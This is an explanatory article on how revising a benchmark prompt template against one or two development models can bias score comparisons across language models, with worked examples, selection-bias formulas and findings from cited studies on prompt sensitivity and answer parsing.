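# How prompt iteration on a benchmark can bias model comparisons made with one shared prompt

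## What does it mean to tune a prompt on a benchmark and then use it for every model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, used to compare language models. Evaluators usually insert each item into a prompt template, a fixed text that contains instructions, formatting rules and sometimes a few worked examples. They often develop the template by testing drafts on one or two models and fixing whatever goes wrong. If they then use the finished template for every model in the comparison, all the models get the same wording, even though it was revised in response to the behaviour of only one or two of them. Part of the gap between two models' scores may then come from the template.

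The prompt text around a test item can determine nearly the whole score. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) asked language models to predict the outcomes of real product and policy decisions using one of five labels: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. One of their systems was the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. With the same weights and scoring code, it got 0 of 11 cases right under a generic instruction prompt and 8 of the same 11 (72.7%) under the prompt their application uses.

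The size of the swing is very uncertain because there are only eleven cases, each worth nine percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 90% for 8 of 11, and 0% to 26% for 0 of 11. Chance is still a poor explanation for the swing, because eight cases changed, all in the same direction, which would happen about once in 128 times if the two prompts were equally good. This model was also the most prompt-sensitive of the three that the team tested this way.

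The cause was mundane. Under the generic prompt the models made up labels of their own, such as "delay_release" and "rollback", and the scorer gave credit only for an exact match with one of the five. Khedar and colleagues put this as a ceiling. If η is the share of answers that fall outside the permitted labels, then

accuracy = (1 − η) × (share correct among the permitted answers),

so accuracy can never exceed 1 − η, however good the model's judgement. A human marker might well have accepted "delay_release" as "delay". The fine-tuned model did worst under the generic prompt because training had bound its output format to the application's prompt. Here the team had fitted a model to a prompt, whereas an evaluator who revises a template fits the prompt to a model, but in both cases one model and one wording end up matched.

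### From item to score

*PetriBench* (2026) is a reasoning benchmark with a simple scoring procedure. The answer to every question is either a whole number or True/False. Each question goes into a template that requires a closing line with the words "Final Answer:" and the value. The model writes its reasoning and should then add that line. A small program called a parser searches the reply for the marker and takes the value after it. If the marker is missing, the parser takes the last free-standing number (or the last True or False) in the reply. The value counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer, and the benchmark score is the share of questions scored as correct.

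If the right answer is 7, a reply that ends "Final Answer: 7" earns the point. But if a correct solution ends "the answer is 7, reached in 4 steps", the parser finds no marker, takes the last number, 4, as the answer, and gives the model no credit. Other evaluators use more elaborate parsers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five text patterns in turn on multiple-choice replies and then has a second language model pick out the letter.

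Models differ greatly in how often a parser fails to read their answers. In the tables of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's replies to one set of science questions, but on almost none of the replies from the next size up. On a harder set, it failed on 47.4% of replies from a small Llama-3 model and 1.3% from the largest Gemma-3. Those are small models, but the problem also affects the most capable ones. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems in the style of the linguistics olympiad, found that light repair of badly formatted answers raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, while scores did not change for runs that were already well formatted.

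An evaluator who notices such losses can write a better parser or change the template until the outputs parse. Changing the template affects the models' outputs, and the effect may differ between models.

### How a template changes

Prompt iteration means revising a template after seeing how models respond to it, and it usually starts with whichever model is at hand. The evaluator drafts a template, runs some items and reads the output. If the model refuses, chats before answering, or takes a word in an unintended sense, the evaluator adds a sentence and runs it again. After a few rounds of this pilot, the outputs look right and the evaluator freezes the prompt, so that no later result can change it. The evaluator then uses this shared final prompt for every model in the reported runs. Any model whose outputs the evaluator read during the pilot is a development model.

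*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) describes a short version of the process. The researchers had a language model score academic papers, looked for inconsistent or inaccurate output, and adjusted the prompts' wording. An important change was adding the words "critical" and "hypercritical". They used only the final prompts in the reported experiment. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, describes a stricter version with a written procedure for each round. A new prompt replaces its parent only if the overall score on the development items rises and the kind of error it targeted also moves. If the score rises but the targeted error does not move, the gain is treated as possible noise and another run is required. If the score stays flat or falls, the next attempt has to change something else.

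That protects well against chasing noise, but not against fitting the wording to the model under test. The study doesn't need the second protection, because it logs results separately for each model. The problem arises when a prompt revised this way is then used for models that played no part in the revision. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists "adjusting formatting to match model expectations" among the useful kinds of revision. This is reasonable when only one model is being tested, but when several models share a prompt, someone has to decide which model's expectations to match. For instance, in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) revised his prompts four times using games played only by Claude Opus 5, then froze them for a comparison of six models.

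This bias can arise even when the evaluator doesn't want a particular result. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares adjusting prompts to p-hacking, in which researchers vary their data and tests until a result reaches statistical significance, and acknowledges that people may do this without being aware of it. Even an evaluator who favours no model can introduce bias by fixing an ambiguous instruction because one model misread it. The fix is sensible, but it addresses that model's problem first.

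### Models watched, items used, results kept

A sentence such as "we refined the prompt in a pilot" leaves three separate facts open, and they have different consequences.

Which models the evaluator watched while writing the prompt matters even when there was hardly any iteration. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) used a single untuned template per dataset, but it wrote the templates for Jev, the model it was evaluating, and gave the same text to two open-weight models as reference points. The paper states this in its limitations. Of the candidate prompts in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the one in a style meant for GPT-4.5 produced the lowest agreement between almost all pairs of models, which hints that such tailoring can affect results. But models can agree on wrong answers, so this is weak evidence about which models gained.

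The score also depends on which items the evaluator used to tune the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) ran an automatic prompt optimiser with GPT-5 on a legal classification task. When the 64 test items were held out, meaning they played no part in choosing the prompt, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When the optimiser received those same test items as feedback, it rose to 61. This was one run on one model, but the difference between 3 extra correct answers and 17 is hard to dismiss. NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning data from reporting data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

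Held-out items, however, don't remove the bias that comes from tuning the prompt on only some of the models. Suppose an evaluator tunes the prompt on one set of items and reports scores on another, but reads only one model's outputs while tuning. That model's score is a fair estimate of how it does on new items with this prompt, but comparisons with the other models may still favor it. Another evaluator may read every model's outputs equally closely but tune on the test items. All the scores are then probably too high, though the gaps between them may be roughly right.

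Results from earlier wordings can also stay in the data after a prompt changes. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) changed its instruction files after recording some trials, adding a section on where to find the figures and correcting the source of one problem statement. Only a trial's log shows which text the model received, so the paper tells readers to cite the logs. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) corrected prompts that lacked some spaces between sentences and left a 50/50 win probability unstated, then collected the reported data for all the post-trained models again with the new wording. The one base model, Llama-3.1-405B, was no longer available from its provider by then, so its results come from the older wording, and the paper labels them preliminary. Strictly, the models in cases like these don't share one final prompt, and a reader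 who assumes they do will misread the comparison.

### Three other problems that look similar

Ordinary prompt sensitivity is how much one model's score changes when the same task is worded differently. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) gave three models 27 prompt configurations each and measured how far their marks fell from human ones. Depending on the configuration, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 grade points, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's from 8.8 to 9.5, and the best configuration was different for each model. If an evaluator picks one wording at random, this sensitivity makes the comparison somewhat arbitrary without systematically favoring any model. Iterating on one model turns this sensitivity into a bias toward that model, because the evaluator keeps the wordings that worked for it.

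Training-data contamination means that a model met the benchmark's items, or their answers, during training. The information then sits in the weights and goes with the model from one prompt to the next, whereas prompt iteration puts information about a model into the template. An evaluator can rule out the first and still have the second. Khedar and colleagues checked their fine-tuning data against their benchmark of fifty decisions and found no shared cases, no matching documents and at most one company name in common; the swing from 0% to 73% happened anyway. (Their audit did not cover what the models had read in pretraining. The fifty episodes are public and many are famous, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 84% of them right from the title of the decision plus definitions of the labels. That may be good inference, or it may be memory of how the stories ended.)

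Judge bias enters after the models have replied. When items have no single correct answer, evaluators often have another language model grade the replies, and that grader may prefer a certain style, or its own. An evaluator can correct this by grading the stored replies again, but correcting a slanted template requires new runs, because the template has already shaped the replies. The exact-match scoring of the five labels uses no judge, but it does depend on the answer key. Khedar and colleagues settled that key with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models they compared, and they acknowledge the circularity.

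### What the same words leave unequal

*TriEval* (2026) gives the usual reason for using a common template: every model received the same one, so differences in the responses come from the models and not from the phrasing. A common template does remove differences in wording, but the comparison can still be unequal in other ways.

Some of the inequality comes from outside the evaluator's prompt. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that commercial systems may add instructions that researchers cannot see. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that some models may need a special template to turn on their reasoning mode, so a standard template would not test them at their best. How well the wording suits each model matters more here, and a second experiment by Khedar and colleagues shows how it can affect a comparison. They gave every model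 the application's prompt on all fifty cases, then the same prompt with an added block that defined the five labels and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Without the added block | With the added block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

Under the first prompt, the fine-tuned model beat all three commercial models by statistically significant margins. Under the second, the test detected no difference between it and any of them, but fifty cases are far too few to show that they are equal. Individual scores also varied between sessions: Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68% in one and 80% in another under nominally identical conditions. A plausible reason for the change between prompts is that, without definitions, the commercial models overused the answer "mitigate", which the fine-tuned model did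 not. "Mitigate" was correct in ten of the fifty cases, but the commercial models gave it 33 to 36 times without definitions and 16 to 19 times with them.

Within each column, every model received the same instructions. The first version left out something that the commercial models needed more than the fine-tuned model did. Revising a template against one model's mistakes can produce the same imbalance without any training. The evaluator fixes the omissions that caused this model's errors, but not those that cause errors only in other models, because nobody has seen those errors.

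## How can tuning on one model change the gap between two?

Let A be the development model and B a model whose outputs the evaluator never read. Each revision the evaluator keeps can change both models' scores, and the reported gap changes by the difference between the two effects. Small invented examples show how these effects can differ.

### Repairs that suit one model

Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 problems, but the parser misreads 15 of those answers because A adds a sentence of commentary after them. Model B solves 78, and the parser misreads 3 because B wraps the number in a typesetting command. A scores 65 and B scores 75. After reading A's replies, the evaluator adds a rule to the prompt that the number must be alone on the last line, with nothing after it. A recovers all 15 points and scores 80. B follows the rule but keeps the typesetting command, so it stays at 75. B's ten-point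 lead has become a five-point lead for A. A's true lead is two points, so the second result is more accurate than the first, but it overstates A's lead by three points.

Larger models don't always have fewer parsing failures. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that the parser failed on 21.2% of the largest Apertus model's replies to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 4.9% for the much smaller Apertus and 3.6% for the largest Gemma-3. If the large Apertus had the right answer in 40% of those unparsed replies, a template that fixed only its formatting would add about 8 points to its score. Parsing can fail far more often than this. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that only two of 1,000 outputs from Gemma-4 could be parsed. Both were correct, so the model scored 0.2% on all items and 100% on the parseable ones.

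Teams that tune for their own system mostly get rid of such losses. Many competitors in *The IOL-AI Challenge* wrote format prompts for each task or retried until the output parsed. Repairing their answers afterward barely changed their scores, but it helped some untuned frontier models a lot. Uneven losses don't always change how models rank. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored Korean-language replies with a better answer extractor, some models' scores changed but the rankings stayed nearly the same.

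An instruction can also correct a tendency that only one model has. Suppose the task is to flag risky contract clauses, and 50 of the 100 clauses are risky. A flags too many. It catches 45 risky clauses but also flags 25 harmless ones, for a score of 70. B catches 42 and wrongly flags 8, for a score of 84. The evaluator then adds "flag a clause only if you are certain" to the prompt. A now catches 42 and wrongly flags 13, which raises its score to 79. B, which did not overflag before, now flags too few. It catches 32 and wrongly flags 3, so its score falls to 79 and the 14-point gap disappears.

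Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured such shifts in toxic comment detection. They compared 36 prompts with a plain starting prompt on Gemma 3 12B, using the lower of the model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones as the score. Thirty-one prompts changed this score significantly, 14 upwards and 17 downwards, but none significantly raised the average of the two accuracies. The prompts had mostly changed how readily the model labelled comments toxic, and those from automatic optimisers shifted this tendency differently on GPT-4o-mini.

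Worked examples convey a style as well as a format. An evaluator who needs three sample solutions might copy them from A's best replies, which are three lines long. A would answer as before, but B, which usually writes eight lines and checks its result, would imitate the samples, skip the check and lose four problems in a hundred. The template mentions neither model, so a reader who inspects it for bias will probably find none. The parser can also push towards short answers. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, 33 teams tried letting the model reason in writing before it answered. This lowered scores on average, partly because the extra text made answers harder to extract, and none of the top six teams kept it. A rule against visible reasoning may lower a model's score much more if the model relies on that reasoning than if it does well without it.

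### Stopping early and keeping old rows

Iteration usually ends when A's outputs look right. Suppose the first draft of the prompt has five faults. Three of them cause errors in A, while B is affected by one of those three and by the other two. The evaluator fixes the three that affect A and stops, which leaves two faults that still affect B and none that affect A. None of the fixes made B worse, and one improved it, so the bias comes entirely from stopping once A's faults were fixed.

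This imbalance has occurred before in machine learning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) examined image classification with little training data, where researchers tended to tune their own new method but run the standard baseline on default settings. Once properly tuned, the baseline beat its published results by large margins. The new methods' results on the same benchmark were much closer to their published ones.

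Keeping rows from an earlier prompt can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose A scores 50% under version 3 of the template and 58% under version 4, and the evaluator has already run half the items for A under version 3. If the evaluator keeps those rows and runs only the rest under version 4, A scores about 54%, while B gets version 4 on every item. If the old rows are as hard as the others, taking a share w of a model's rows from a version that scores d points lower reduces the model's score by w × d points.

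The error goes the other way if the evaluator keeps the successes and reruns only the failures. Suppose A gets 60 of 100 items right under version 3. To save money, the evaluator reruns only the 40 failures under version 4, which gives A a second attempt at its hardest items, while B gets only one attempt at its own. A gets 10 of the 40 right, so the evaluator records a score of 70. A full run of version 4 would have given 62, because with the new wording A also fails 8 items it got right under version 3.

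### Revising until a model misbehaves

When a benchmark measures bad behaviour, tuning the prompt to elicit that behaviour from one model can make that model look worse rather than better. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often models agree with a user's false claim. Under the first draft of the prompt, A and B both do so in 10% of conversations, which is too rare to study. The evaluator makes the user more insistent, reads A's replies, and revises the prompt until A agrees 40% of the time. Under the final wording, B agrees 25% of the time. B now looks more honest, but the evaluator searched only for pressure that works on A.

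The closest experimental evidence is older and concerns test items, not prompts. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 target models. They trained simple classifiers on the target's internal representations of the items, removed the items that were easy for these classifiers, and ranked separately trained models on the rest. A model built on the same pretrained base as the target never rose in the ranking and nearly always fell several places, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

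Rankings also became unstable among the other models. With the strongest filters, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on two of the datasets, so a few answers could change a model's rank. Revising a prompt until it is very hard could bring the scores close together in the same way.

### How large the shift can be

Suppose the evaluator has K candidate prompts. Across prompts like these, A's score is normally distributed with mean mA and standard deviation sA, and B's with mean mB and standard deviation sB. The two scores have correlation r, which is 1 if the wordings that help A always help B in proportion, and 0 if knowing A's score doesn't help predict B's. Assume for now that the evaluator measures A's score without error and keeps the prompt on which A does best.

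The largest of K draws from a normal distribution is, on average, c(K) standard deviations above the mean. A table from the University of Washington gives c(K) as 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) is accurate only for very large K, and for 10 draws it gives 2.15. So A gains c(K) × sA on average.

B's score has one part that moves with A's and one part, ε, that is independent of it:

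B − mB = r × (sB / sA) × (A − mA) + ε

Choosing the prompt by A's score does nothing to ε on average, so only the first part moves. Putting A's gain into it gives B a gain of c(K) × r × sB. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, a paper on search algorithms, states the general result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. Subtracting B's gain from A's gives the shift in the gap:

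shift = c(K) × (sA − r × sB)

The baseline here is the gap averaged over all such prompts. With both deviations at 3 points and r = 0.3, the formula gives these average changes, in points:

| Candidate prompts | A gains | B gains | Gap shifts towards A by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing between just two drafts produces more than a third of the shift that choosing among ten does. A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, because Marchenko and Somov found 0.28 between Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini for the effects of 25 prompts on the toxicity task, using the measure described above.

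The bias vanishes if the evaluator fixes the prompt without seeing any results, since K is then 1 and c(1) is 0. It also vanishes when sA equals r × sB. For two equally sensitive models, that requires r = 1, so every change of wording must affect both alike. If B is much more sensitive to wording than A, tuning on A can favour B. With sA = 1, sB = 4 and r = 0.5, choosing the best of ten candidates on A raises A's score by 1.5 points and B's by 3.1.

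### Tuning on the average of all models

To reduce this bias, an evaluator may score every model on each prompt and keep the prompt with the highest average. This helps, but it still favors some models unless every model's score has the same covariance with the average. Suppose the scores of three models, A, B and C, each have a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts. The scores of A and B, perhaps two versions from one company, correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with C's.

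The average score then has a variance of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 2.32. Each model gains c(K) times the covariance between its score and the average, divided by that standard deviation. The covariance is 6.0 each for A and B and 4.2 for C, so with ten candidates A and B gain 4.0 points each and C gains 2.8.

Tuning on A alone would have given A 4.6 points, B 3.7 and C 0.9. Tuning on the average score cuts the shift between A and C from 3.7 points to 1.2. The remaining shift arises because A and B are similar and pull the average towards wordings that suit them both. Counting C's score 1.75 times as heavily as A's or B's would even out the gains, but an evaluator could find that weight only by first measuring how every model responds to many prompts.

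### Selection by luck

In practice, A's score under each prompt comes from a limited number of items, and a prompt can win because it happened to do well on those. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes the general effect, known as the winner's curse, in which the estimate for the chosen candidate is typically too high even if the estimate for each candidate was unbiased before the choice.

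Suppose the real differences between prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise specific to each prompt also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, and the best of ten prompts looks 1.54 × 2.83 = 4.4 points better than average. Real differences account for 4/8 of the variance, so only half of that lead, 2.2 points, carries over to held-out items. Animal breeders use this relation to predict the gain from selection, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. By their measure, a 125-item test has about 2 points of noise if any two prompts get different results on one item in ten.

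Both luck and the real fit between prompt and model inflate A's lead on the tuning items. Suppose B's real prompt effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.3 with A's, and B's noise is unrelated to A's. B then gains about 0.7 points from the chosen prompt, and the gap shifts towards A by 3.7 points on the tuning items and 1.5 points on held-out items. Using more tuning items would reduce the luck but make it easier to find the prompt that truly suits A, so more careful tuning can leave a larger bias on held-out items. With no noise at all, that bias would be 2.2 points.

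The number of items makes a large difference in real searches. In a pre-registered experiment, Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that the excess builds up early, while the candidates are close, and becomes negligible once one is clearly better.

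Marchenko and Somov calculated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They removed each prompt's observed advantage over the starting prompt, resampled the test items 4,000 times, and recorded the best apparent gain each time. They scored prompts by accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst, which is noisier than accuracy on the whole test. On the toxicity task, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the average of 2.7 expected from luck. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from luck, so the search had found a real improvement on that task.

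Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that readers of a tuned score can confuse: which candidate looked best on the items used in the search, and what score the whole tuning procedure would reach, on average, on fresh items. Only the answer to the second predicts performance in use, and even a good estimate may not show which of two closely matched models is better. In simulations, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected the inflated scores of two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, but the models were still hard to rank with 500 tasks.

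### Where real revision departs from the formula

The formula treats the candidates as independent draws that the evaluator compares all at once. Real revisions are few, and each starts from the one before. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewrites of the same instruction resembled one another more than they resembled the original, so four rewrites offered less variety than four independent prompts. On one question-sorting task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting prompt. After the first round, across the tasks and models tested, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, and a few were disastrous. When a person fixes faults by hand, the first fix may help far more than a random draw would, and the tenth may barely help.

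Keeping a revision whenever the score rises introduces another error. Suppose a revision lowers A's true score by 2 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured score will still rise about one time in six, and when it does, the revision will appear to gain about 1 point on average. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) warns that bias too small to matter in one decision can build up over a sequence of them. This may be partly counteracted because once a lucky prompt is in place, later revisions have to beat its inflated score on the same items. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this but couldn't establish the cause.

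The number of prompts an evaluator wrote is also a poor guide to K. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes adapting an analysis to the data as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led the analyst to make different choices. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues include decisions about when to stop among the ways analysts reuse data. One of their bounds depends on the number of possible histories. If everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into k yes-or-no answers, at most 2ᵏ different analyses could come next, and the risk that the next one misleads is at most 2ᵏ times the risk on fresh data. Five keep-or-discard decisions allow up to 32 histories, even if the evaluator wrote only six prompts. This is a worst case, and the actual harm is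 usually much smaller.

The assumption of normal scores fails when a model is near the ceiling. If A gets 97% right, rewording the prompt can add at most 3 points, and many prompts will look equally good. The choice among them then depends on a handful of items, and B's score can land almost anywhere in its usual range. If the evaluator starts from a bad draft prompt on which A gets 60%, a much larger shift is possible.

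The average over all candidate prompts is the wrong baseline for revisions that correct outright errors. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, had marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key read "entire_limb". After the benchmark's developers gave such items a fixed set of answers to choose from, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. The gap between two models could have changed by as much as 4.5 points, but going back to the faulty version would not make the comparison fairer. The same is true of a template with a missing word or a contradictory instruction. An evaluator who discovers such a fault through A's output should fix it.

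## Does wording matter enough to reorder models?

Two models switch ranks when a new wording shifts their relative scores in favor of the lower-scoring model by more than the gap between them. How often this happens depends on the size of the gap, how much each model's score varies with wording, and r, the correlation between the two models' scores across wordings.

Suppose again that each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings and that r is 0.3. The gap between the models then has a standard deviation across wordings of

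√(3² + 3² − 2 × 0.3 × 3 × 3) = 3.5 points.

If B is 2 points better on average, a wording picked at random still puts A ahead 29% of the time. This falls to 8% if B is 5 points better, and to almost zero at 10 points. If B is 2 points better but the evaluator keeps the best of ten wordings for A, A's chance of coming out ahead rises from 29% to about 65%.

### Paraphrases and punctuation

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Sixteen were open models, and the other four were OpenAI models tested in a smaller side experiment. For two of the benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote each task's instruction many times, and an annotator discarded versions that changed the meaning. That left about 240 wordings per task for LMentry, a set of simple language puzzles, and 175 for the harder BIG-bench Hard. The third benchmark had 7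 to 12 wordings per task, all written by people. The open models answered 100 items for each wording, but only the 11 largest were tested on BIG-bench Hard.

The team proposed replacing the single score with summaries over all n wordings. If s(i) is a model's score under wording i, then

average performance = (s(1) + … + s(n)) / n

maximum performance = the largest of s(1), …, s(n)

The maximum suits a developer choosing the best prompt for one product, and the average suits anyone who wants to know how a model handles whatever users type. A combined score multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the difference between the maximum and the average, which penalises models that do well only under a few wordings. The choice of summary can greatly change how good a model looks. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on the maximum, with 74%, but averaged 17% and 15%.

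Mizrahi and colleagues report that on "the vast majority" of tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the three best by average or maximum, but they don't say how many tasks that was. For the four OpenAI models, the ranking under the original instruction agreed with the ranking by average on five of ten LMentry tasks and with the ranking by maximum on four.

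They also measured how closely the model rankings agreed across all the wordings, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With hundreds of wordings, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard.

W is a better guide to how much wording reorders models than the paper's more striking result, that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed. With 240 wordings there are 28,680 pairs, and a score near 50% on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points, so the rankings from the worst pair would disagree strongly even if wording had only a modest effect.

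Some effects were large and specific to one model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions such as "write a word that excludes the letter" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, that formatting alone can change a model's score. They varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options on 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and on several tasks the difference was more than 70 points.

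These changes sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items.

### Do the same wordings help different models?

Sclar and colleagues conclude that the effect of a format "only weakly correlates between models". They took pairs of formats and counted how often the one that was worse for one model was also worse for another. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. It happened 57% of the time for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, 56% for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version.

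If the scores are roughly normal, two formats keep their order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so these percentages correspond to an r of about 0.23, 0.18 and 0.34. Measurement noise pulls such counts towards 50%, and the true correlations are probably somewhat higher. The claim of a weak correlation holds up, even between a model and its own fine-tuned descendant.

A more direct estimate comes from *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025). Six models read the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life-science articles and rated each on the four-point scale that the UK uses to assess research. For each of 58 similar prompts, the study measured how well a model's ratings matched those of one human expert. It then checked whether the prompts that worked well for one model also worked well for another. The correlations were:

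| | Gemma 3 | Magistral | Qwen3 | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 0.29 | | | | |
| Qwen3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | | | |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.34 | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.28 | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.68 | −0.05 | −0.23 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The median of the fifteen is 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Marchenko and Somov found on toxicity detection. Four are negative, and the most negative is between Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, because the two models responded differently to the same instructions. Telling the model to score the article "based on the title and abstract" hurt Gemma 3, but GPT-4.1-mini did best with prompts of that kind. Inviting fractional scores tended to help Gemma 3 and hurt GPT-4.1-mini. An evaluator who tuned the prompt on Gemma 3 would sensibly delete the first instruction and add the second, and both changes would hurt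 GPT-4.1-mini.

With a standard deviation of 3 points for each model and ten candidate prompts, the range of correlations in the table makes a large difference to the bias:

| r | B gains | Gap shifts towards A by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| −0.68 | −3.1 | 7.8 |

The individual correlations are imprecise. If the 58 prompts were unrelated, an estimate of 0.25 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.5. The prompts fall into fewer than twenty families of near-identical wordings, so the interval is probably wider. Every model except Gemma 3 ran each prompt only once, which adds noise and pulls the correlations towards zero. The results also come from a single task with one human marker.

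In the same data, the ranking of fairly recent models can change depending on whether they are compared by their average over the prompts or by their best prompt. Leaving Gemma 3 aside, Llama 4 Scout came fourth of five on its average, at 0.19, behind GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. On its best prompt it scored 0.40 and came second, behind GPT-4.1-mini's 0.45.

Newer models also differ in which prompt changes affect their essay marking. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate essays under 27 prompts each. The prompts combined three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three kinds of guidance about how marks are usually distributed, and three marking procedures. The level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation between prompts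 in Gemini's error, but had no detectable effect on the other two models. The marking procedure mattered most for GPT (35%) and Claude (32%), and the guidance on distributions mattered only for Claude (24%).

An evaluator who refined the marking criteria on Gemini during the pilot would therefore be working on the part of the prompt that matters most for Gemini and perhaps hardly matters for the other models. The lack of a detectable effect on those models is only weak evidence that there is none, because there were just 27 prompts per model and the interval around Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%. The prompts also differ in content as well as wording, so they are more like the revisions people make in a pilot than like paraphrases.

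### Is the sensitivity in the models or in the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. A rigid parser may accept a right answer under one template and reject it under another because the model phrases it differently. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

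On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they first scored the open models by likelihood, which means taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Then they let the models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one matched the correct answer. The average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
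|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

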